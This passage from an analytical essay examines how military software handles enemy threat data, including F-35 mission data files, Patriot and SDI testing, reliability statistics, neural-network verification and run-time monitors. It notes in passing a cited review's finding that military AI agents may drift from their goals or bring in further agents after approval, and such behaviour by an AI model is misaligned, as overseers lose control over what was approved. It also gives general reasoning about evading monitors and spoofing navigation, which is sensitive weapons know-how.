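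DIA and DOT&E run a joint group that supplies threat information to testers. According to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)*, the group reviewed the missile-defence threat report in the same year and identified emerging threats for it. The group's database holds details of about 3,380 threats, which gives some idea of how much information must be kept up to date.

### Enemy data kept apart from the program

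Programmers can store an enemy radar's characteristics in a threat library, a data file that the program reads. If they write the characteristics directly into the code instead, every change to that radar requires a new version of the program. The Pentagon calls such data *intelligence mission data*, and GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2016) gives radar signatures as an example.

Electronic warfare, the use of radio signals to detect, jam or deceive an enemy's equipment, depends heavily on such libraries. An aircraft's warning receiver picks up a radar's pulses and measures properties such as their frequency, their length and the interval between them. The software compares these measurements with the library and shows the pilot which radar is probably transmitting. The library's entry for that radar may also specify how to jam it.

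A threat library makes assumptions about the enemy easier to change, but no more certain. Suppose an enemy radar sends a pulse every 400 microseconds, a friendly radar sends one every 440, and the receiver measures the interval to within 5 microseconds. The library assigns intervals from 395 to 405 to the enemy radar. If the enemy changes the interval to 420, an analyst can change the entry to 415–425 without changing the program. But if analysts know only that the new interval is somewhere between 360 and 450, an entry that covers that range will also match the friendly radar.

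Updating a data file can also change only what the programmers made changeable. If the enemy radar starts randomly varying the interval between pulses, a range of intervals wide enough to cover the variation will also match other radars. The library then needs a field for the pattern of variation, and the program must be able to measure that pattern. Choosing the fields therefore also means making an assumption about how an enemy radar can change.

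The F-35 fighter keeps enemy data in *mission data files*, which crews load separately from the aircraft's software. Specialist laboratories compile these files, which describe the radars and other systems the aircraft may meet in a particular region. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* shows how long a change to the software itself can take.

| Software version | Test versions planned | Test versions needed | Planned release | Actual release | Months from first test flight to release |
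|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | April 2021 | September 2021 | 13 |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | May 2022 | May 2022 | 13 |
| 30R08 | 3 | at least 13 | March 2023 | not yet released by September 2025 | more than 45 |

According to an earlier DOT&E assessment, the F-35 office had already extended the development cycle for each version to 12 months, starting with 30R08.

DOT&E's 2025 report shows the drawback of a library with too few fields. When an enemy change requires a new field, the update has to wait for a software version like 30R08. Changes that fit the existing fields can be handled sooner by revising the mission data files, but the report does not give a time for those revisions, so it does not show how much sooner.

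### Signals kept secret until war

Ships, aircraft and satellites record foreign radars whenever they transmit, so in peacetime armed forces avoid using some frequencies, pulse patterns and jamming techniques, called *war-reserve modes*. A library cannot contain such a mode before the enemy first uses it unless a spy, a defector or a captured radar reveals it.

A radar's antenna works well only over a certain band of frequencies, and its transmitter has a maximum power, so an analyst who has studied photographs of the antenna can make a rough entry for signals that nobody has heard. The software can also label such a signal "unknown" and respond cautiously, though this has the difficulties described earlier for unknown objects.

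Once the enemy uses a reserve mode, the defender can record it and add it to the library. An enemy with three such modes can wait until the defender has added the first before using the second. If each update takes 30 days, the library will lack a signal in current use for a total of 90 days. Secrecy also has a disadvantage for the enemy, because crews get little practice with a mode they are not allowed to switch on, and faults in it may first appear in combat.

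### The update cycle

When an enemy's characteristics change, someone has to notice the change, record data on it, diagnose the software's failure, modify the program or library, retest it and distribute the new version. Writing the modification often takes only a small part of the total time. In 1991, the corrected software for the Patriot batteries was released five days after the Israeli data arrived, and took another ten days to reach Dhahran.

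Noticing and recording anomalies is easy to neglect because it has to happen before anyone knows there is a problem. DOT&E reports that F-35 pilots sometimes have to restart their mission systems in flight, which could have severe consequences in combat. The maintenance system can't log these restarts automatically, and pilots have tended to underreport them. If an enemy signal caused some of the restarts, analysts would have to look for the pattern in an incomplete record.

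Suppose a team needs 30 days to update the software: ten to notice a change and record enough data, eight to diagnose the failure, two to modify the software, six to retest it and four to distribute it. A programming tool that halves the modification time saves one day, while a recorder that halves the first step saves five.

### How often the software is out of date

A simple model gives the effect of this delay. Suppose that relevant enemy changes arrive at random, one every *M* days on average, and that each takes *L* days to answer. The software is out of date at a given moment if at least one change arrived during the previous *L* days. The average number of changes in that time is *L*/*M*, and for random arrivals the probability of none is exp(−*L*/*M*). The share of time during which the software is out of date is therefore

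1 − exp(−*L*/*M*)

The share is 22 per cent when *L* is a quarter of *M*, and 63 per cent when they are equal. The formula still holds if the time to answer varies from one change to the next, provided *L* is the average time.

The formula assumes that the organisation can work on any number of changes at once, but GAO's account of overstretched analysts suggests that it can't. If a single team deals with changes one after another, the share rises to *L*/*M*, and when *L* reaches *M* the team can no longer keep up. The table compares the two cases for an enemy who makes a relevant change every 120 days on average.

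| Days needed to answer each change | Out of date, all changes handled at once | Out of date, one change handled at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 22% | 25% |
| 60 | 39% | 50% |
| 90 | 53% | 75% |
| 120 | 63% | backlog keeps growing |

If the enemy made one change a year that needed a new program, and each new program took 13 months, as the F-35's 30R06 and 30R07 did, the software would be out of date 66 per cent of the time. If each took 45 months, it would be out of date 98 per cent of the time. The F-35 figures only illustrate the scale, because those versions were not responses to particular enemy changes, and their times run from the first test flight, not from the discovery of a threat.

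In the model, software counts as out of date whether it fails to recognise one rarely used radar or the enemy's main missile. The model also assumes that the defender notices every change. In practice, the defender can't respond to a change that goes unnoticed, so such changes would accumulate in a long war.

The assumption of random timing favours the defender. When *M* equals *L*, the software is up to date 37 per cent of the time because random changes sometimes leave gaps longer than *L*. An enemy who makes each new change just as an update arrives keeps the software always out of date, without making changes any more often. However, analysts who forecast a change correctly can prepare the update in advance, so that *L* is zero for that change. Critical intelligence parameters are meant to make this possible.

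### Fast updates and new faults

The model also leaves out faults that the updates themselves introduce. Suppose a relevant change arrives every 60 days, and a team can update the software in 20 days without retesting or 30 days with it. The software is out of date 28 per cent of the time without retesting and 39 per cent with it. But if one in three untested updates introduces a fault that takes another 30 days to repair, and retesting would have caught every such fault, then software updated without retesting is either out of date or faulty 39 per cent of the time, the same as with retesting.

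An outdated library entry affects recognition of one enemy system, while a fault in a new program version may affect the response to all of them. This is a good reason to retest a new program more thoroughly than a new library entry, though an entry can also do harm if someone sets its parameter ranges wide enough to match a friendly radar.

The F-35 shows that this risk is real. In the 2025 fiscal year, its operational testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on software version 30R08, six of them in the most serious category. Many of the 17 concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions, which DOT&E took as a sign of inadequate testing during development. The testers had stopped testing the version in February 2024 because it was unstable and had critical deficiencies. Slow updating had therefore not prevented new faults, and each round of repairs took more time.

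MDA has made faster changes to THAAD, an American system that intercepts ballistic missiles near the end of their flight. It deployed updates to THAAD's radar and fire-control software in response to real events, in a year when the system helped defend Israel against Iranian and Houthi missiles. DOT&E said the updates "should undergo appropriate operational testing". MDA had good reason to correct software in use against real attacks, but without such testing there is less evidence about what else the corrections changed.

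TETRA's researchers have also studied machine learning for faster reprogramming of electronic-warfare systems, including *online learning*, in which a model keeps adjusting while in use. This could reduce *L* to minutes for some signals, but nobody would have tested the adjusted model before it acted. An enemy who knew how the model learned could transmit misleading signals for it to learn from.

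### Learning during a war

By July 2026, the war in Ukraine had lasted more than four years, long enough for a team with a 30-day cycle to complete over 50 updates. The Financial Times, in its October 2025 report on the Iskander, also described how Ukraine passes data from Patriot engagements to the Pentagon and the American manufacturers, including Lockheed Martin, which makes the PAC-3 interceptor. Officials told the newspaper that the resulting upgrades often lagged behind Russian tactics.

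Outsiders cannot easily check how much these upgrades have helped. Published interception rates are not a reliable measure, partly because some batteries lacked interceptors. DOT&E reports that even it has no access to the Army's data for assessing Patriot's performance. The Army and the manufacturers are therefore judging their own corrections, and a manufacturer's statement that an upgrade works against the latest missiles is a claim rather than an independent finding.

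Developers can update recognition models for drones more quickly, because a drone's camera records the images on which the software failed. They collect the recordings, label the missed vehicles, retrain the model and send it to the drone crews. A company that says it can retrain a model in a few days may not be counting the time needed to collect and label enough images or to test the result.

Retraining can also make a model worse at recognising familiar targets. Suppose an old model recognises 95 per cent of uncovered vehicles and 40 per cent of camouflaged ones, and a retrained model recognises 90 and 80 per cent. The old model recognises more vehicles overall if one in ten is camouflaged (89.5 per cent against 89), but the new model recognises more if half are (85 per cent against 67.5). Whether the update is worth sending out therefore depends on what share of its vehicles the enemy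 is currently camouflaging. Developers who test the new model only on camouflaged vehicles will not see that it has become worse at recognising uncovered ones.

Some wars end before a software update can arrive. The war between Iran and Israel in June 2025 lasted 12 days, so a correction that took 30 days would have come too late even if work had begun on the first day. MDA analysed its systems' performance in real events that year, and DOT&E called the analysis "highly valuable" for improving the software. Those improvements can help in a later war if the next enemy uses similar missiles, or if the enemy is Iran again and it has not changed its missiles.

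Parnas objected that a nuclear attack would leave no time to correct the software. This is still true, because an intercontinental missile reaches its target in about half an hour. Faster updates can keep the software's threat assumptions closer to the latest intelligence up to the day of the attack. But no country has used intercontinental missiles and their decoys in war, so there are no combat recordings to use in correcting those assumptions.

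## What testing can establish

Before a war, most of the evidence that a weapon system will work comes from tests. A test can show how the system performs against the test targets. Whether it would do as well against the enemy's missiles depends on how closely those targets resemble them.

### What a run of successes shows

If a battery has a probability *p* of destroying its target in each firing, and the firings are independent, the probability that it succeeds in all *n* test firings is *p*ⁿ. At a reliability of 95 per cent, the probability of 58 successes in a row is 5.1 per cent, and of 59 it is 4.8 per cent. After 59 successes without a failure, testers can therefore claim a reliability of at least 95 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, meaning that a less reliable battery would pass the same test less than one time in twenty.

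The table gives the number of firings for other claims, all at 95 per cent confidence.

| Claimed reliability | Firings needed with no failures | Firings needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Software makes independent firings hard to arrange. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study for the US Congress, points out that software fails when particular inputs and a particular state of the program together trigger an error, not at random. Fifty-nine firings at identical targets under identical conditions may therefore test the program little more than one firing would. They count as 59 independent firings only if the testers choose the conditions at random from the whole range that their claim covers.

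The study also notes that earlier failure data no longer apply to a component once programmers modify it. Strictly, then, each update sets the count of firings back to zero. Engineers can argue that a small change leaves most of the old results valid, but that argument rests on their analysis of the program, not on the firings.

### When the enemy differs from the test targets

Suppose the 59 targets covered everything that intelligence analysts expect, but the analysts see a 20 per cent chance that the enemy's missiles differ from them in some important way. Nobody knows how the battery would perform against such missiles, so the lowest figure consistent with the evidence is zero. The reliability that the tests support is then

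0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.76

or 76 per cent. More firings at the same kinds of target hardly help. After 299 successes the figure rises to 79 per cent, and no number of successes can take it above 80. If the testers instead add new kinds of target until the analysts' 20 per cent falls to 10, and the battery still earns its 95 per cent over the wider range, the figure rises to 85.5.

The 76 per cent is an average over possible wars. In four wars out of five the battery would stop at least 95 per cent of the missiles, and in the fifth it might stop none. The 20 per cent chance of that fifth war is a judgement that the test firings cannot confirm or correct. It may even depend on the tests, because an enemy who learns which targets the battery has hit has a reason to build a different missile.

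### Small samples in missile defence

The American system against intercontinental missiles, GMD, hit its target in 11 of 20 attempts by the American Physical Society's count. If the attempts had been independent trials of one unchanging system, a true success rate of 35 per cent would produce a record at least that good about one time in twenty, and a true rate of 74 per cent would produce one that bad or worse about as often. The true rate could therefore plausibly lie anywhere in a range of almost 40 percentage points, and any doubt about whether the targets were realistic would add to the uncertainty.

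Reliability is more uncertain in the cases that matter most. Even if both tests at intercontinental range had hit, they would support a reliability of only 22 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Complex decoys had still not been tested in 2021, so the tests support no reliability above zero against them. GMD's 20 attempts took about a quarter of a century, and at that rate 59 would take around 75 years.

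According to the Office of Technology Assessment, testers of Safeguard, the American missile-defense system of the 1970s, installed a version at Kwajalein, a Pacific missile range, and fired one or two missiles at it at a time. Such a test can show that the software tracks a warhead, but not that the computer will finish its calculations on time when hundreds arrive together.

### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

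A reliability of 95 per cent may be enough for shooting down missiles, but commanders are likely to demand far more when the software has to hold fire on friendly aircraft. Suppose they will accept no more than one misidentification in every million flights by friendly aircraft. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the software meets this standard, testers need about three million flights without an error. At 1,000 flights a day past the battery, this would take more than eight years, during which nobody could change the program.

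Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in 1993 that it is impractical to test software for long enough to show that it is reliable enough for lives to depend on it. Designers of flight controls may aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would have to run the software for three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running at once. Combining several separately written programs doesn't avoid the problem, because designers can multiply the programs' failure probabilities only if the programs fail independently, and testers would need an equally impractical amount of time to show that they do.

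Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They reasoned that if software has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. More generally, after *t* hours without a failure, the chance of running for *s* more without one is about *t* / (*t* + *s*). For 99.9 per cent confidence that the software will run for another ten hours without failing, it must already have run for nearly 10,000 hours without a failure, under similar conditions.

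### Widening the tested conditions

Testers can't try every condition. The Office of Technology Assessment cites the computer scientist John Shore, who estimated that checking every sum of two numbers on an eight-digit calculator, at one a second, would take about 1.3 billion years. But testers can choose conditions so that a limited number of tests could reveal errors in more of the software's assumptions about the threat.

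Testers can run a designed experiment, in which they vary several conditions together according to a plan. Take five conditions with two settings each: a slow or fast target, a shallow or steep dive, a weak or strong echo, one object or ten, and jamming off or on. Testing every combination would take 32 firings. A well-chosen half takes 16 and usually still lets the testers separate the effect of each condition from the effects of pairs acting together. They estimate each condition's effect by comparing eight firings with the other eight. If they used the 16 firings to change one condition at a time, they would have only two or three firings for each change, and would miss a fault that appears only when a fast target arrives during jamming.

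The plan can expose false assumptions only about conditions on the list. At Dhahran, the overlooked condition was the computer's running time, which officials had no reason to list because they assumed it would stay short.

Testers also need targets, and because they seldom have the enemy's missiles, they use substitutes, such as a rocket that flies a similar path or a drone with reflectors that strengthen its echo. A substitute flies through real air and produces real sensor noise, so testing with one can reveal the designers' mistakes about the physics. In the 1997 sensor test, for example, a balloon unexpectedly inflated only partly.

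But the builders of a substitute target need figures for the enemy's speed, echo and shape, and they often take them from the same intelligence reports that the software's designers used. If the builders share the designers' assumption about speed in the first section's example, the battery will hit the substitute and still ignore the enemy's slower missile. Testing against a captured missile avoids this problem, but only for that version.

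Testers can simulate thousands of engagements that nobody could afford to carry out with real missiles. Suppose 10,000 simulated engagements give a success rate of 97 per cent, with a random error of only about 0.3 percentage points. The testers then check the simulation against 20 live firings under matching conditions, and all 20 succeed. That result is compatible with a true reliability as low as 86 per cent, so the testers cannot tell from it whether the simulation is right or 11 points too favourable. They would learn much more by comparing measurements, such as the predicted and actual tracking error at every look, than by comparing hits, but still only about the kinds of flight that took place.

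If engineers build the simulation and the software from the same threat model, all 10,000 runs rest on the same assumptions. The Missile Defense Agency's models illustrate this danger. The Office of Technology Assessment thought missile defence simulations were particularly hard to validate. Engineers normally validate a simulation by predicting something and then observing whether it happens. For missile defence, they would have to predict the atmospheric effects of many nuclear explosions and guess which countermeasures the Soviet Union would choose.

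The last method is to have a *red team* play the enemy and try to defeat the system, preferably with full knowledge of how it works. This is the best of these methods for finding threat assumptions that an enemy could deliberately make false.

A red team's results can't be turned into a reliability figure, because its attacks are not a random sample of those an enemy might use. If ten attacks fail, the defender learns only that those ten ideas do not work. The team's choice of attacks is also limited by its budget, by safety rules, and by sharing some of its own side's beliefs about what the enemy can build. In a simulation, the team can try almost anything the simulation can represent. A live range provides real physics, but the team can change much less there because someone has to build each new target and make sure the debris falls in an empty area.

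### The dispute over testing the SDI software

Parnas compared SDI with military aircraft. Even a minor change to an aircraft's software goes through extensive ground tests and then flight tests that closely approximate battle, and faults still appear in combat. He wrote that nobody had ever installed a large software system without extensive testing under realistic conditions. Because SDI could not be tested this way before its first use, he wrote, "no knowledgeable person would have much faith in the system".

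The panel from which he had resigned replied in December 1985. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) accepted his premise: short of a war, there could never be a full-scale test. Its members pointed out that nobody could fully test America's offensive nuclear forces either, and that people had confidence in them because the missiles work independently. If one type of missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can scale the result up to a large attack, since one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's. (Twenty tests are few even for this purpose, because 16 hits are compatible with a true rate of about 60 per cent.)

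The panel wanted to make the defence testable in the same way. It proposed dividing the satellites into battle groups that could act with little coordination, so that testers could examine each group separately and infer how the whole would perform. Without coordination, two groups would sometimes fire at the same missile. Preliminary simulations of attacks on rising missiles suggested that the defence would need about 20 per cent more shots, which the panel thought acceptable in return for simpler software. It rejected the contractors' designs it had seen because they required software too sophisticated to test adequately.

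The panel also recommended using several simulators so that their results could be checked against one another, red teams to devise attacks, and *in-line testing*, in which engineers feed simulated data to the real satellites in orbit. It admitted that some useful coordination would remain, such as preventing too many warheads from reaching one area, and that testers would have to rely on simulation to test it.

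When all the parts of a system rely on the same assumption about the threat, testing them separately gives weaker evidence that the whole will work. Suppose ten battle groups each have an 80 per cent chance of working. If unrelated faults cause the failures, the chance that all ten fail is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If the only cause of failure is a decoy that defeats every group, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the enemy has it, the chance that all ten fail is one in five. The average number of working groups is eight in both cases. Separate tests would uncover many of the unrelated faults, but every group would pass until someone tested it against that decoy. Offensive missiles have less of this problem because most fly to fixed points on a map and do not have to recognise anything.

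The panel expected that having different companies supply different groups would keep one company's mistake from appearing everywhere. This protects against programming errors, but does little against an error in an intelligence report that every company has received. The panel's advice on simulators had the same weakness. It wanted several simulators so that their results could be checked against each other, but it also wanted them all to use the same abstractions and models, so that the same input would produce similar results.

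Tests of the parts can also fail to predict how the whole system will perform under heavy load. The panel itself warned that complex computing systems may work perfectly under light loads and fail under heavy ones. Adams's 1990 Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, describes an American military message network that worked satisfactorily in routine use, but whose performance fell drastically in an exercise when operators connected more regional centres. Loosely coordinated battle groups would reduce this risk, though they would still exchange some messages.

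Congress had asked the Office of Technology Assessment for its own analysis, and the office put Parnas and Charles Seitz, a member of the Eastport panel, on its advisory panel. In 1988 the office judged that there was "a significant probability" that the system would fail catastrophically in its first real war. It defined catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90 per cent of the expected performance, so that a system built to destroy 10,000 warheads would stop 1,000 or fewer. It also judged that the software might fail the more realistic of the possible peacetime tests. Officials of the SDI Organization, which ran the programme, replied that adequate testing would be possible and that the armed forces had deployed the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis ship defence without complete system tests.

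The office reached its judgement by comparison and did not attach a number to it. It listed seven characteristics of large systems that people have come to trust:

- long use, including rough use;
- a predictable environment;
- a low cost of failure;
- stable requirements;
- well-understood predecessors;
- a simple design;
- disciplined development.

The American telephone network had all seven. SDI lacked the first five, and nobody could assess the other two because no design existed. Even so, engineers from Bell Laboratories had told Congress that new telephone equipment rarely worked reliably when they first connected it. At that point, despite extensive tests, its software contained about one error in every thousand lines. Adams quotes an early estimate of 10 million lines for SDI's software, which at that rate would start with 10,000 errors. Parnas considered such counts a diversion.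 He cared about whether anyone could be confident of having found the last serious error.

The comparison with Minuteman and Aegis is partly fair, because no weapon receives a complete test. But a Minuteman does not have to tell warheads from decoys. Aegis does have to recognise its targets, though its crews can practise against drones and its programmers can correct it after a first battle. The Office of Technology Assessment also noted that the Soviet Union would partly control how often the SDI software had to be changed and retested, a difficulty that neither Minuteman nor Aegis faced to the same degree. Success in simulated battles would give some confidence in the software, but nobody could measure how much.

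According to Adams, the SDI Organization set up a National Test Bed in 1988 to run simulations of this kind. The United States never deployed the system, so the forecast of catastrophic failure was never tested. The Eastport panel had a sound method for limiting the number of faults that only a full-scale test would reveal. Parnas's objection about unknown enemy characteristics remained largely unanswered, because the proposed simulations would have needed the same missing information as the software.

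### Testing AI-enabled systems

In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies examined how the Air Force tested systems that use artificial intelligence. It found that the service was at an early stage and had no standard, repeatable process, and it recommended that a senior leader take charge of this testing. The study is now mainly a record of where the Air Force started.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, reissued in January 2023, calls for realistic tests to show that a weapon works as expected against adaptive adversaries who use realistic countermeasures. It also calls for further testing after changes to the system. In December 2024 the Pentagon added a manual on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers who follow this guidance still have to decide which countermeasures are realistic, which means making an assumption about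 the threat.

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, now has fewer people to question such decisions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, roughly half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support. He said the cut would remove redundant work. The armed services run most of the tests, while DOT&E approves the test plans for major programmes and reports independently on the results.

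The office has continued to publish critical findings, including those on the F-35's software and on missile-defence models described in the previous section. The cut may do more harm at the planning stage, where fewer analysts can check whether the proposed targets resemble the enemy. If nobody checks, the system may pass every planned test, and the results will not reveal the omission.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices. They identified eight assumptions about the system under test that underlie established methods, and argued that AI agents weaken all eight. An agent here is software that pursues a goal over many steps, chooses its own sources and tools, and keeps a memory. The review covers agents for managing battles and excludes narrow rule-based systems and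 classical machine learning, so its conclusions may not apply to recognition software.

Richard and colleagues explain that, for any weapon, test evidence supports a claim about the system in service only as far as the tested version, the conditions, the sampled cases and the measures match reality. Testers must bound the possibilities well enough for a sample to represent them, though they need not list every possible behaviour. They can do this for a rule that requires a speed between two stated values, but not for an image classifier if the enemy may cover its vehicles with anything.

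The finding that test results for agents become outdated also applies to fixed classifiers, but for a different reason. An agent changes in service because it accumulates memories, even when nobody has updated it. A fixed classifier's test results lose their value when the enemy changes, even though the classifier itself stays the same.

Other findings about agents do not apply to fixed classifiers. An agent may act differently each time it attempts the same task, drift from its original goal, or bring in further agents after it has been approved. A fixed classifier normally gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image, and it has no goals to drift from. A model that keeps learning during use, like those in the electronic warfare research, lies between the two, and the warnings about changing systems apply to it more strongly than to a fixed classifier.

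Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented methods cannot support broad claims about how a whole agentic system will behave, but may support narrower claims as the methods mature. For a missile battery, a narrow claim might be "at least 95 per cent reliable against these three types of missile, at speeds between 850 and 1,300 metres per second, without decoys". Fifty-nine successful firings can support that claim with 95 per cent confidence, provided testers choose the missile types, speeds and other conditions at random from the stated range.

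## What proof, run-time checks and limits on use can establish

Test firings sample only some of the conditions that a claim covers. A mathematical proof can cover every input, including ones no tester would think of, but it shows only that a program agrees with a written specification. In a 1985 essay, Parnas concluded that such proofs could not make the SDI software reliable.

### Parnas on proving programs correct

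Some of his reasons concerned the techniques of the time. The proofs he had seen were for programs of well under 500 lines that performed easily defined mathematical tasks. The most practical methods worked only for programs that do one thing at a time. In 20 years he had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would get the right answer despite a hardware failure, and he thought its assumptions were extremely unrealistic. He also expected a long proof to be unreliable if only its author had read it.

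Researchers have since overcome some of these difficulties. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what all the others may do) with about 8,700 lines of code. A computer checked each step, so the proof did not depend on human readers to find errors. The work took roughly 20 person-years. At that rate, the 10 million lines once estimated for SDI would take about 23,000 person-years, though better automation could greatly reduce this.

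Parnas's main objection, which would apply to a program of any size, was that nobody had a specification for missile defence that could be trusted. He wrote of a correctness proof, "I do not know what such a proof would mean if I had it." Klein and colleagues could specify their kernel because its designers decide how it should handle memory and messages. A specification for SDI would have had to describe how to recognise warheads and decoys that Soviet engineers designed.

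This objection still holds for any proof that a system will stop the enemy's missiles. But Parnas also found it inconceivable that anyone could convincingly prove even a small portion of the SDI software correct. That claim was too sweeping, because engineers can specify some useful properties, such as never firing without authorisation, without knowing what a warhead looks like.

### Proofs about neural networks

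A trained classifier has no written rule for recognising a tank, so researchers usually prove a more modest property called *local robustness*. They take an input *x* that the network classifies correctly and choose a small distance ε (epsilon). The network is robust at *x* if every input within that distance receives the same class:

if |*x′*ₖ − *x*ₖ| ≤ ε for every *k*, then class(*x′*) = class(*x*)

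For an image, *x*ₖ is the brightness of pixel *k*. There are too many altered images to try one by one, so a program called a *verifier* calculates limits on the network's scores.

An invented network with only two inputs shows how. It calculates

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

*m* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ − 0.1

and answers "tank" if *m* is positive and "truck" otherwise. The input (0.8, 0.3) gives *m* = 0.3, so the answer is "tank". With ε = 0.1, *x*₁ can be anything from 0.7 to 0.9 and *x*₂ anything from 0.2 to 0.4. The verifier first works out each range separately: *h*₁ is at least 0.3 and *h*₂ at most 0.3, so *m* is at least −0.1. This does not settle the matter, since *m* might be negative.

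The estimate is too pessimistic because it combines the lowest *h*₁, which occurs when *x*₁ is 0.7, with the highest *h*₂, which occurs when *x*₁ is 0.9. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If *x*₁ + *x*₂ is at most 1, *h*₂ is zero and *m* is at least 0.2. If the sum is greater than 1, *m* equals 0.9 − 2*x*₂, which is at least 0.1. *m* is positive in both cases, which proves that the network outputs "tank" throughout the neighbourhood.

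Each unit like *h*₂ that could be either zero or positive can double the number of cases, so 30 such units could produce about a billion. Good verifiers rule out most cases without examining them. In the Verification of Neural Networks Competition, held annually since 2020, teams run their verifiers on the same networks and properties under a time limit. The networks have ranged from aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 units to an image classifier with about 138 million adjustable numbers, added in 2022.

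But a verifier that can process a large network may still prove only a weak property of it. Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Training*, trained networks to make such proofs easier and tested them on small colour photographs. When each brightness value could change by up to 2 levels out of 255, they proved robustness for about 63 per cent of the test images. At 8 levels, they proved it for only about 35 per cent, and the network classified about 52 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly.

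An image of a new enemy weapon will usually lie outside all of these neighbourhoods. A change of 8 levels is barely visible, while a camouflage net or a different turret changes many pixels by much more. Even the same tank may fall outside the neighbourhood of its own image after turning by a degree or two, because bright spots in radar images come and go with small changes of angle. The proof does not cover images outside the neighbourhoods. If an image of a new weapon does fall inside an old weapon's neighbourhood, the proof guarantees that the network will give it the old weapon's label, whereas an open-set detector would ideally answer "unknown".

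Proofs about collision-avoidance networks can be more informative because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so engineers can state properties that cover wide ranges of flight. For a small classifier that works on tracks, they might prove that it never labels an object in level flight below 750 metres per second as a "missile". This protects friendly aircraft if they fly that way, which the defender can check with its own air force.

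### What can be proved without knowing the enemy's weapons

Engineers can prove that rounding in the software's arithmetic never shifts a range gate by more than a stated distance, however long the computer has been running. Attempting such a proof would have exposed Patriot's timing fault at Dhahran. The proof needs an upper limit on the target's speed, which designers can set well above anything physically plausible. It also assumes that the clock ticks at the right rate.

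**Deadlines.** Suppose updating one track takes a processor at most *C* seconds and must be finished before the next look, *T* seconds later. If the processor always works first on the task with the nearest deadline, and switching between tasks takes no time, it meets every deadline as long as

*C*₁/*T*₁ + *C*₂/*T*₂ + … ≤ 1

With an update time of 0.2 milliseconds and 20 looks a second, each track uses 0.4 per cent of the processor. If a fifth of the processor is reserved for other work, the rest can handle 200 tracks. Engineers can therefore prove that the program never misses a deadline, provided it refuses any track beyond the 200th. This proof requires a reliable figure for the longest update time, but no forecast of the attack. If 300 objects arrive, the program will meet every deadline but leave 100 of them untracked. The requirement that the battery engage every missile therefore still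 depends on an assumption about how many objects will arrive.

**Refusal to fire.** The decision to release a weapon can pass through a small program that checks the place, the time and the authorisation, and can do nothing else. Such a program might be within the 500 lines that Parnas mentioned. Suppose commanders allow strikes only within a distance *R* of a given point. The program calculates the target's distance *d* from that point and permits the shot only if

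*d* + *e*₁ + *e*₂ + *w* ≤ *R*

where *e*₁ is the largest navigation error, *e*₂ the largest error in locating the target relative to the weapon, and *w* the furthest the weapon can land from its aim point. With *R* at 5,000 metres and the other three at 50, 100 and 150, *d* can be at most 4,700.

The program doesn't need to identify the target, but it depends on the navigation error staying within 50 metres. An enemy transmitter that imitates navigation satellites could shift the calculated position by two kilometres, and the weapon could then strike nearly two kilometres outside the area without the program breaking its rule. Inertial navigation, which adds up the weapon's own measured accelerations, is immune to false signals, but its error grows over time. If that drift is at most one kilometre an hour, after ten minutes *e*₁ is about 170 metres, and the largest permitted *d* falls to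 4,580 metres.

A limit on the period of use likewise depends on the clock, which false satellite signals can also shift if satellites supply the time. A check on authorisation works only if the enemy has not stolen the codes and the person who gave permission understood the situation.

A program that never fires would satisfy all of these requirements not to fire. An enemy who jams the authorisation link can make the battery hold fire, and everything the engineers have proved will still hold. The proofs establish limits on where and when the weapon can do harm, but they do not establish that it will hit the right target or hit anything at all.

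### Monitors that watch for a false assumption

A *run-time monitor* is a program that compares what the sensors measure with what the designers assumed and takes a set action when the two disagree. If the assumptions for the battery in the first section are true, its sensors will measure every enemy missile at 1,150 metres per second or more and every friendly aircraft at 750 or less. A speed between these two values must mean that an assumption is false or that the sensors have detected something the assumptions leave out, such as debris or an enemy aircraft. The monitor would raise an alarm about the 900-metre-per-second missile, which the firing rule ignores, even though it had no information about such a missile.

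Engineers can also monitor whether a target moves as the tracking filter assumes. They divide each residual by its expected standard deviation, square the result, and add up the last ten values. If the filter's model is right, the sum averages 10 and exceeds 29.6 only once in a thousand times. If the target manoeuvres so that typical residuals are twice as large, the average rises to 40, and the sum exceeds 29.6 about 69 per cent of the time. The monitor does not need a model of the manoeuvre, but with one look a second it needs ten seconds of data. If a missile turns only in its last three seconds, only about three of the ten values will reflect the turn before it lands.

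An enemy who knows the monitor's limits can try to stay within them. A missile flown at 700 metres per second would pass for a friendly aircraft under both the firing rule and the speed monitor. As with the speed threshold, the missile would lose much of its range unless it could brake late in its descent. Monitoring several features makes evasion harder only if those features are hard to imitate together.

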